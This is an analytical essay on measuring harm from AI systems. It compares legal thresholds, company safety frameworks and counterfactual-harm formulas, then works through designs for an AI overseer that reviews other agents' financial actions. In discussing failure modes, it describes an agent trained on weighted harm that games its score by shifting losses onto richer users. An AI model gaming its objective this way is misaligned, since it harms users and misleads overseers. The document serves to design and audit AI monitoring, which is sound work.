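Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. From 2024 its thresholds described what a model could do, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses capability levels, several of which refer to extra harm "at severe scale".

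Describing capabilities makes sense for these policies because a company can test whether a model gives useful instructions for a weapon more easily than it can predict the financial damage from an attack. But such descriptions are little help to a designer who must compare a £400 loss with a £4,000 one.

Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The state's definition of that risk starts at losses of just over $1 billion, so developers can't rely on the higher figures alone.

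### Rules for how a model treats people

Other company documents govern a model's conduct in ordinary conversations, where the stakes are closer to those of a bank or gambling company. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) describes the character and judgement the company wants the model to have. When a request might lead to harm, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether it would fall only on people who have consented. Claude should also weigh the safety of vulnerable groups, among other values. Under OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, models should prefer steps that are easy to undo, and teenagers receive extra protections.

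| Text | Number of people | Reversibility | Vulnerability | Ability to bear the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | No | No | No |
| EU draft guidance on incidents | Scale and scope | Yes | No | Partly, through livelihood |
| EU guidelines on banned practices | Scale | Yes | Yes | Partly, through socio-economic situation |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands | Yes | No | No |
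| Claude's constitution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by name |

Claude could consider Ann's means when judging severity. If she asks for help moving £400 to a "guaranteed" investment and mentions that the rent is due on Friday, a sensible adviser would treat the loss as more serious than the same loss to Carol. Claude may have more information than a bank would, because people explain their circumstances in conversation. Anthropic deliberately relies on judgement instead of a formula, which is reasonable for advice because Claude can ask a question or give a warning and leave the choice to the user.

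Relying on the model's judgement is harder to defend when it has to rank cases. Suppose Claude reviews two agents' pending actions and has time to investigate only one. One agent may permanently lose £300 of a poor user's money, and the other may lose £5,000 that a rich user could get back after a month of phone calls. The constitution gives Claude good reasons to care about each loss, but an auditor couldn't use it to show that either choice was wrong. The monitor's designer has to specify how to weigh such losses, or accept that the weighting may change from one version of the model to the next.

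### How databases and classifiers score severity

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs a monitor of AI incidents, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harms such as injury, violations of rights or damage to property. Its definition of a serious incident covers similar harms, mostly with the word "serious" added, so it offers little basis for a common scale.

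The European Commission wants its reporting rules to match the OECD's wherever possible. But *AI Act Incident Notification* points out that the OECD based its working definition partly on the one then proposed for the AI Act. The agreement between the two definitions therefore doesn't help anyone decide how large a loss has to be to count.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, has hosted more detailed schemes. An early one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology graded severity from negligible to critical and recorded deaths and financial cost separately. It also recorded whether the harm fell unevenly on different groups, with financial means as one of the options. This is a useful model for an alert because a reviewer can see the financial cost and the victim's means side by side before anyone combines them. The scheme depends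 on news reports, though, which seldom mention what the victims earned.

Researchers have also trained classifiers to find conversations where a lot is at stake. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes a text. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the conversations directly, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Developers can therefore use probes to screen every conversation and send only the suspicious ones to a monitor that needs more computation.

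The researchers called a conversation "high-stakes" if the text indicated that it might lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on artificial conversations labeled by a language model. The probes therefore learned to detect what that model labeled as significant, and those labels may or may not take the victim's means into account. Gambling risk models trained on self-exclusion have the same weakness.

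A designer can test fairly easily which measure a classifier uses by writing pairs of conversations that differ in a single fact. In one, a user about to send £400 to an online seller has £450 left until payday. In the other, the user has £40,000 in savings. If the classifier gives both the same score, it is probably using an absolute measure, whatever its developers intended. If the scores differ, the designer can vary the sum in one conversation until they match, to estimate how much extra weight the classifier gives to the poorer user's loss. The same test would be useful for the harm scale that Anthropic used to grade Claude Code sessions, with a two-person firm and a multinational as the victims.

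### The same billion dollars

Suppose an AI model acting without human oversight steals slightly more than $1 billion. It could take the money from a single firm with yearly revenue of $100 billion, or take just over $1,000 from each of a million households that live on $20,000 a year after tax. Under the state laws, these are equal catastrophes, as long as the million thefts count as one incident.

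The firm has lost 1% of a year's revenue. Each household has lost 5% of a year's income, or 60% of a month's, and many will miss rent or borrow at high interest. People eventually bear the firm's loss too. If it falls on a million shareholders with incomes of $200,000, each of them also loses about $1,000. But at the British Treasury's elasticity of 1.3, a dollar counts about 20 times as much for the households as for the shareholders.

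Treating the two thefts equally does little damage when both pass the trigger, because the developer has to report either one. The ranking is wrong when one theft falls just below the trigger. If the model robs 900,000 of these households, the total is about $900 million, which isn't legally a catastrophe, while a theft of $1.1 billion from the firm is.

The single-incident requirement adds to the imbalance. A firm can lose $1 billion in one transfer, while stealing the same amount from a million households would probably take months and involve many banks. A developer could argue that the household thefts were ten incidents of $100 million each, all far below the threshold.

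A dollar figure also gives more weight to expensive property. If an AI-assisted cyberattack destroys homes, the damage reaches $1 billion after about 1,700 homes worth $600,000 each, or 10,000 homes worth $100,000 each. The figure leaves out much of what follows a loss, such as overdraft fees or an eviction, because these aren't property damage in the ordinary sense.

Both states exclude falls in the value of shares, for the good practical reason that a large company's shares can lose $1 billion on a bad headline. But these laws also wouldn't count a retired couple's loss if an AI system set off a panic and their share fund fell from $100,000 to $60,000.

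### Why a law might still use a fixed figure

A developer has to assess catastrophic risk before anything goes wrong, when it doesn't know who the victims will be. It can roughly estimate whether a cyberattack on a payment network would cost more than $1 billion, but not how much the victims would have in savings.

A fixed figure gives a company less to dispute after a disaster. Penalties under SB 53 reach $1 million per violation, so a developer facing one would have a strong incentive to claim that the victims were insured or could afford the loss. The Dutch regulator and Hillside disputed how to establish customers' incomes in a case involving only 12 accounts. A similar dispute about a million households could last for years, but developers have only 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York.

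Outsiders can also check a total more easily than a welfare estimate. California will review each year which models and developers SB 53 should cover, and the law requires officials to aim for simple definitions that people outside the company can verify. The same reasoning applies to the definition of harm, although the instruction doesn't cover it.

Even a fixed figure can be hard to apply. Property in these laws can be intangible, and if a model steals a company's secret designs, one expert might value them at $200 million and another at $3 billion. Before the event, the developer can only forecast the loss. A measure based on victims' means would have all these difficulties, and someone would also have to find out what each victim could afford.

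The strongest point in favour of the state laws is that legislators wrote them for disasters. Both states specify that the new duties add to existing ones, so the ordinary law on theft, fraud and consumer protection still applies. A family that loses $1,000 to an AI scam needs a refund, which a report to an emergency agency about catastrophic risk wouldn't get them. Copying the $1 billion figure into a monitor that protects individuals would be a mistake, but that is no criticism of the legislators.

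Legislators could cover the 900,000 households without asking what anyone earns, for example by adding a trigger for incidents in which more than 100,000 people lose at least $1,000 each. The laws already count victims when the harm is physical. This trigger wouldn't distinguish Ann from Carol, but with that many victims, most would usually have ordinary means, and an auditor could check the number from bank records. New York could consider the change from 2028, when the office that runs the RAISE Act must start publishing a yearly report that can recommend changes to the law.

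## Writing the measure into an AI overseer's objective

The state AI laws deal with disasters, so they don't help a designer whose monitor has to notice when an AI agent loses £400 of a user's money. Such a monitor may be an AI overseer, which reviews what other AI agents are about to do, such as paying an invoice or selling shares. The designer gives the overseer the objective of keeping harm low. That requires a measure of harm and a baseline, the situation the overseer compares an outcome with to decide whether the agent harmed anyone.

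### Worse off than what?

Suppose Ann, who has £1,000 a month, asks an agent to claim £400 of benefits, and the agent never sends the form. She has lost nothing compared with what she had before, but £400 compared with what she would have had if the agent had sent it.

The most widely discussed definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. The designer chooses a default action and a utility function U, which gives a number for how well off the person is. Then

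harm = average of max(0, U under the default action − U in fact)

The average covers everything that might have happened under the default action, given what did happen. The maximum prevents a gain in one scenario from cancelling a loss in another.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A cautious treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a risky one cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive. Compared with no treatment, the cautious treatment harms nobody, but the risky one harms 10% of patients, because half of the people it kills would have recovered on their own.

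An objective that counts only survivors can't tell these treatments apart, so Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm:

V = U − λ × harm

The number λ (lambda) measures how averse the agent is to harm. At λ = 0, the agent accepts any harm that comes with a slightly larger benefit, and at λ = 1 it needs at least twice as much benefit as harm. Penalizing harm can reduce it without giving up much benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

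Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's objective depends only on outcomes, with no comparison to what would have happened otherwise, some change in its environment will lead it to choose needlessly harmful actions, even after retraining. The proof doesn't show how likely such a change is, but it is a reason to put that comparison into the objective.

The amount of harm recorded depends heavily on the choice of default. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who turns every patient away counts as harming nobody. Likewise, an overseer that compares every payment with doing nothing could block all of Ann's bill payments and record no harm while her late fees piled up. The formula allows other defaults, and for a routine task the obvious one is the user's instruction carried out correctly.

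That default is less useful when nobody is sure what the user wanted. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an agent, much as an insurer would, for how much riskier each action is than a safe version of the same action. For "pay invoice", the safe version is a draft payment that waits for approval. A contract fixes these defaults in advance, so the agent's operator can't pick whichever one makes an action look least risky. A designer should also fix the default in advance, whatever it is.

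### A default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use a default utility *d* instead of a default action. This is the level of welfare that a person can reasonably expect. If the agent's action caused the outcome, then

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where *u* is the person's actual utility and *u′* is their utility under an alternative that was open to the agent. The harm is the largest figure that any such alternative gives.

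In one example, a restaurant bill comes to $100 and the customary tip is $20, but the customer has only $5 in cash. If she leaves $1, she harms the waiter by $4, not $19, because she couldn't have left more than $5. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm.

For the two treatments, they take a cure as the default and compare each treatment with the other and with doing nothing. They calculate that the cautious treatment harms 16% of patients, because four-fifths of the 20% who die would have survived with the risky one, and that the risky treatment harms 20%. The cautious treatment comes out better under both methods, but Richens and colleagues find that it causes no harm.

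People often disagree about the default against which harm is measured. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern describe a driverless car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, too soon to give its driver, Bob, the ten-second warning it should. It steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob is better off than he would have been in the crash, but he insists that he could have swerved to safety if the car had warned him. Beckers and his colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition traces such disputes to the choice of default. An overseer needs a number, so it can't leave the dispute open, and its designer should at least publish the default.

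A default utility can also make measured harm depend on the victim's means by accident. Suppose the designer sets *d* at the welfare of someone with £1,500 a month. A thief who takes £5,000 of Carol's £10,000 leaves her far above that level, so the harm is zero. Ann is already below it, so every pound she loses counts. Richens and colleagues object that definitions of this kind miss the harm done by someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot from a winner who remains rich. Beckers and colleagues let the default vary with the situation, so a designer can avoid the problem by setting *d* at the welfare the victim would otherwise have had.

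### Where the victim's means come in

Neither formula specifies how much utility £400 is worth. Richens and colleagues leave that to whoever applies the method, who therefore chooses between size and means by choosing U. The measure is absolute if U is the person's money, and utility-weighted if U is the welfare curve with η above zero.

Designers can easily choose money as the measure without noticing. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment for Alice. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies her stake by 20, so a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss. One that also avoids risk may cancel the investment, and will never make a trade that is certain to add $10, because the trade doesn't reduce her risk. A harm-averse assistant never lowers her expected return, and with enough harm aversion it makes the $10 trade. Utility in the example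 is measured in dollars, so the assistant would act the same way whether Alice was a student or a millionaire.

Suppose an agent proposes a trade with a 95% chance of earning the user £30 and a 5% chance of losing £400. The default is to leave the money alone, and λ is 0.25. In pounds, the expected benefit is £28.50 and the expected harm is £20, which the penalty raises to £25, so the overseer should approve the trade for any user. On the welfare curve with η = 1, it should still approve the trade for Carol, whose expected benefit is 0.0028 against a penalised harm of 0.0026. It should refuse the trade for Ann, whose expected benefit is 0.028 against a penalised harm of 0.032.

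λ sets how much worse it is to cause a loss than to miss an equal gain, and η sets how much a pound matters at a given income. If a designer raises λ out of concern for poor users, the overseer will also become more cautious with Carol's money.

Two recent frameworks for AI agents measure financial harm by the amount of money involved. *AgentDoG* (2026), a system for diagnosing unsafe behaviour, defines financial harm as monetary loss. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,249 test cases, built by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. It includes the amount of a transfer under "harm intensity", which it defines as independent of context. It also varies how defenceless the target is, but its example contrasts a minor with a tech-savvy adult, not a poor person with a rich one.

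An overseer's objective can also count victims and ignore what they lose. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the harm rate (how often people end up worse off than under the baseline) from the harm value (how much they lose). In an invented example with four patients and two rounds of treatment, giving everyone surgery both times produces a total outcome of 30 but harms half of them on average. Switching to medication in the second round lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter. Their main method penalises the rate, which works when every harm is about equally bad. Applied to payments, it would treat a £1 overcharge and a £5,000 theft alike.

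Li and colleagues have to assume a correlation to estimate the harm rate, and no data can confirm it because nobody can see how the same patient would have done on both treatments. An overseer of payments usually has an easier task. If an agent sends £400 to the wrong account, the user would otherwise have had £400 more.

Comparisons based only on how often people are harmed can also form a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an invented example with three options for tuberculosis. Judged by the chance of harm, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment, weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones, and no treatment is better than weak antibiotics. This happens because the baseline changes with each comparison and a small harm counts as much as a large one. An overseer that measures every action against the same default and gives each a single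 score can't produce such a cycle.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank options by expected utility, but the ranking depends on the utility function. With one function, the three options tie. With another, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last, and a third reverses that order. All three functions put the outcomes in the same order and differ only in how much better one outcome is than another. The choice of η can reverse an overseer's decisions in the same way.

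### Which action should the overseer check?

Suppose two agents are each about to make a payment, and the overseer has time to check only one. Carol's agent has a 2% chance of losing £5,000 of her money, and Ann's has a 5% chance of losing £400 of hers.

| | Carol | Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | £10,000 | £1,000 |
| Possible loss | £5,000 | £400 |
| Chance of loss | 2% | 5% |
| Expected loss in money | £100 | £20 |
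| Expected loss as a share of income | 1% | 2% |
| Expected welfare loss at η = 1 | 0.014 | 0.026 |

The absolute measure ranks Carol's payment first by five to one. The welfare calculation multiplies the harm from each loss, −ln(1 − 0.5) = 0.69 for Carol and −ln(1 − 0.4) = 0.51 for Ann, by the chance that it happens. Carol's loss would be worse on this measure too if it happened, because she would lose half of her income and Ann would lose 40%, but Ann's payment ranks first because it is more likely to go wrong.

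The order switches when η is about 0.7. The plausible range for Britain is 1 to 1.5, so the uncertainty about η doesn't change the decision. At η = 1.3, Ann's expected welfare loss is about 3.6 times Carol's.

The other inputs are less certain. At η = 1, Carol's payment ranks first if the true chance of Ann's loss is below 2.7% instead of 5%, or if Carol's income is below about £6,900. An AI system's estimate of a 5% risk could easily be wrong by that much. Both rankings should also count only money that isn't recovered, so if Carol's bank can usually recover a mistaken payment, her case drops further.

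### Four designs on the same cases

An overseer that can't review every action also needs a trigger that selects which ones to review. The next table compares four designs on actions that are equally likely to go wrong. After essential costs and bills, Ann has £150 a month left, Dan has £100 of his £1,000, and Carol has £6,000. The student lives on money from parents and has a recorded income of £20.

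The last design has two steps. If the possible loss is £50 or more, the overseer looks up the person's means. It then reviews the action if the loss is more than half of what they have left, or if it can't find out how much they have left.

| Possible loss | £150 or more | 10% of income or more | Either | £50 or more, then means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, £400 | Review | Review | Review | Review |
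| Dan, £100 | No | Review | Review | Review |
| Carol, £400 | Review | No | Review | No |
| Carol, £1,000 | Review | Review | Review | No |
| Carol, £5,000 | Review | Review | Review | Review |
| Income unknown, £400 | Review | Can't tell | Review | Review |
| Student, £3 | No | Review | Review | No |
| Ann, £20 on each of 20 days | No | No | No | No |

A monitor that uses a fixed sum needs no personal data, but it would not flag Dan's loss, which would leave him with nothing for the month. A monitor that uses the share of income would flag it, but would also send the student's £3 loss to a reviewer, and the measure can't be applied when the victim's income is unknown.

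Reviewing every case that meets either trigger catches all the losses in the table but takes seven reviews. That is a good choice where reviewers have time to spare and mistakes are hard to undo. If reviewers are short of time, a long queue can do more damage than a higher trigger, as it did in the simulation of Brazil's payment network.

The two-step design reviews the four cases that most deserve it. It would still miss a £40 loss when Dan has only £40 left. Lowering the first step's threshold to £20 would catch that loss, but the overseer would have to check many more people's finances. A bank can do this without asking customers, using data it already holds. An agent that has to ask its user should set a higher threshold, because few people will tolerate questions about their rent every time they spend £20.

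### Losses too small for any trigger

None of the four designs catches Ann's twenty losses of £20, although they add up to £400. Every design should be tested for this and pass only if it counts twenty £20 losses to the same person within a month as equal in total harm to one £400 loss.

Chen's charge for risk passes it. The overseer keeps a running total of a user's exposure and charges each action for the increase in a function Φ of that total:

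charge = Φ(total after the action) − Φ(total before it)

When the charges are added up, everything cancels except the values at the start and the end, so the total doesn't depend on how many steps the loss took. This holds for any Φ that starts at zero and never falls, including the welfare formula. At η = 1, Ann's twenty losses come to 0.51, the same as a single loss of £400. If the overseer ignored the earlier losses and scored each £20 against her full £1,000, the total would be only 0.40.

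With a running total over 30 days, all four designs catch the pattern. The two-step design triggers a review at Ann's fourth loss, the share-of-income design at her fifth and the fixed-sum design at her eighth. These results depend on what the total includes. Chen groups actions by features such as legal entity, period, action type and currency, and warns that his result holds only within a group. If the total restarts each month, an unwanted £10 subscription will go unnoticed, so the overseer also needs a yearly total.

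Small losses can also fall on many people at once. Suppose a faulty agent overcharges 100,000 users by £5 each, and each user has £2,500 a month, like Bill. Each user's welfare loss is 0.002, and the total is about the same as if 390 people in Ann's position each lost £400.

Some philosophers would reject that sum. Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle from Alastair Norcross, in which most people deny that any number of moderate headaches could be worse than one early death. Adding up £5 losses seems less troubling, since the losses are all of the same kind. Even someone who rejects the sum would want a person to review an agent that makes 100,000 wrong charges. The overseer should therefore keep one running total for each victim and another for each agent.

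### Can an auditor tell which measure the overseer uses?

If the overseer learned its idea of harm from examples, people may not know which measure it uses. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study what an observer could work out from an AI system's decisions and their results. They assume that the system acts on an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people observe it.

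Under these assumptions, the observer can put limits on how much harm the system believes a decision does, compared with a default. Suppose users end up fine in 90% of cases under the default and in 80% under the system's decision. The system must then believe that its decision harms between 10% and 20% of users. The result requires a yes-or-no utility, so someone has to define "fine". Defining it as losing less than £150 makes the harm absolute, while defining it as still being able to pay the rent makes the harm depend on the user's means.

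The observer can't do the same for fairness. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair if the system believes it would have turned out equally well had the person belonged to a different group. They prove that any observed behaviour is consistent with the system believing its decisions are perfectly fair. So if the groups are rich and poor users, watching the overseer will never prove that it believes its decisions treat them differently. An auditor learns more by rerunning the same case with only the user's savings changed.

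### How a weighted measure can fail

The most common failure will probably come from missing data. A designer who gives people with no income record the weight for an average income will underprotect them. Suppose an unknown user is equally likely to have Ann's, Bill's or Carol's income. The average of the three incomes is £4,500, which has a weight of 0.47 when η = 1.3 and Bill's weight is 1. The average of their three weights is 1.49, about three times as much. The overseer should use the average weight. Otherwise, people without records will get fewer reviews than people with records who face the same losses.

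A language model may also guess a user's means from what they write. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which models accurately inferred users' backgrounds from artificial conversations, and notes that people of different social and economic status tend to bring up different topics. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that models rarely mention a user's status, but that Meta's Llama tended to suggest "high-end options" to high-status users and "budget-friendly" ones to low-status users. If an overseer assumed Ann had Bill's income because she wrote about sailing, it would give her losses less than a third of their proper weight. If a user's score changes with their vocabulary while their finances stay the same, the overseer is making this mistake. A cautious designer would let such guesses raise the weight of a user's losses but never lower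 it.

The most serious problem arises when a developer trains an agent to keep weighted harm low. Suppose an agent manages money for Ann and Carol and can choose which of them loses money when it makes a mistake. At η = 1.3, its score improves if it spares Ann a £100 loss by causing Carol to lose £1,800. Reducing weighted harm this way would increase total losses in pounds and concentrate them among wealthier users.

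Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when a group's average harm is too far above everyone else's. The penalty wouldn't help if it used weighted harm, because Carol's group would seem to suffer very little. The designer also has to check the totals in pounds. An absolute measure has the opposite fault, since an agent would improve its score by sparing Carol a £110 loss and imposing a £100 loss on Ann.

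Without a cap on the weights near zero income, the reviewers' queue will fill with losses of pennies by people who have almost no income. The full welfare formula also counts losing everything as infinitely bad when η is 1 or above, so a one-in-a-billion chance that Ann loses her whole month's income outranks Carol's certain loss of £9,999. An overseer that follows its objective exactly will then spend all its time on extremely unlikely events. To prevent this, the designer can treat anyone left with less than, say, £100 after a loss as if they had £100 left.

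Harms that aren't financial may get no score. If an agent publishes Ann's medical records, she loses no money. A designer could ask what people would pay to prevent such a leak, but Carol might pay £5,000 and Ann only £500, because Ann has less money. At η = 1, the welfare weight happens to cancel that difference. At η = 1.3, Ann's privacy would count twice as much as Carol's, for no good reason.

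It is better to score such harms separately, as *AgentDoG* does by listing harm to health, security and fairness apart from financial harm. Someone must then decide how the categories compare. *AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks affected groups by severity instead of using money. *The Two Genie Game* (2026), a model of AI governance, scores harm on four scales, and which scales matter most depends on a community's values. A severity ranking can't show whether one serious harm outweighs a hundred mild ones, so an overseer with a limited number of reviews will eventually need numbers.

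Firms need separate treatment. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) lists institutions as well as individuals among possible victims, but a firm has no welfare of its own, and its losses fall on its owners, staff and customers. If the designer applied the personal weight to a company that takes in £100 million a month, a theft of £1 million would count as about £1, and large corporate losses would no longer appear in the queue. A fixed sum is a sensible trigger for firms, together with a check on whether the firm can still pay its wages and bills. The check matters most for a two-person business, where a £10,000 loss may come out of the owners' pay.

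### Is it less wrong to steal from a rich person?

At η = 1.3, an agent that takes £400 from Carol without permission does as much harm as one that takes about £68 from Bill. Many people would find that comparison offensive, because theft is wrong however much money the victim has.

They are right about the theft, but an overseer decides separately whether an agent may do something at all and which doubtful action to review first. The victim's means should affect only the order of review. The overseer should block an unauthorised transfer from Carol's account as firmly as one from Ann's, and the developer should treat both as the same fault when deciding whether to withdraw the agent.

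Comparing outcomes can't replace a rule against theft. Richens and colleagues discuss a robber who takes Bob's golf clubs moments before someone else would have stolen them. Bob is no worse off than he would have been, yet the robber plainly harmed him. They count only the direct effect of the robbery and ignore that it prevented another one. Similarly, a theft of Bob's money is still harmful if a colleague replaces it. The overseer should record the fault in the same way when two agents have access to one account or a bank refunds a loss.

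A rule also protects people from being sacrificed for a better total. Beckers and colleagues consider a healthy man whose organs could save five patients. Adding up everyone's welfare favours killing him. If the default is each person's current state of health, taking his organs harms him, but leaving him alone harms nobody, including the patients. An agent that took £1,800 from Carol to save Ann £100 would do something similar on a much smaller scale.

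This doesn't fully answer the objection. When the overseer can't tell whether Carol authorised a £5,000 payment, a weighted queue may put her case behind Ann's. If held payments go through at a deadline, she could lose money that an absolute measure would have saved. The designer can protect her by cancelling large unreviewed payments at the deadline, though some legitimate payments will then fail.

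### What carries over from gambling

Researchers and regulators have studied false alarms, gaps in income records and poor labels of harm in gambling, and much of what they learned applies almost unchanged to AI agents.

The Dutch trigger level of 30% doesn't suit an AI overseer. It marks the point at which a chosen loss becomes worrying, but nobody sets aside part of their income for an agent's mistakes. The acceptable loss from those mistakes is zero, and the only reasons to set the trigger higher are to save reviewers' time and limit false alarms.

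Net figures are even less suitable for judging AI agents than for judging gamblers. If an agent earns Ann £500 on Monday and mistakenly sends £400 to a stranger on Tuesday, she is £100 ahead. She would have been £500 ahead without the mistake, so the overseer should count the £400 loss.

The objection from personal freedom mostly doesn't apply either, because an overseer can question the agent instead of the user. It can check the agent's instructions and the payee's details, often without involving the user.

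Some users choose the risk. If Carol tells an agent to put £3,000 on a horse and it does, the agent has done its job, and her loss is a gambling loss. The overseer should then treat her as a gambling company would. If she asked for a £30 bet and the agent added two zeros, the other £2,970 is the agent's mistake, even if she could afford to lose it.
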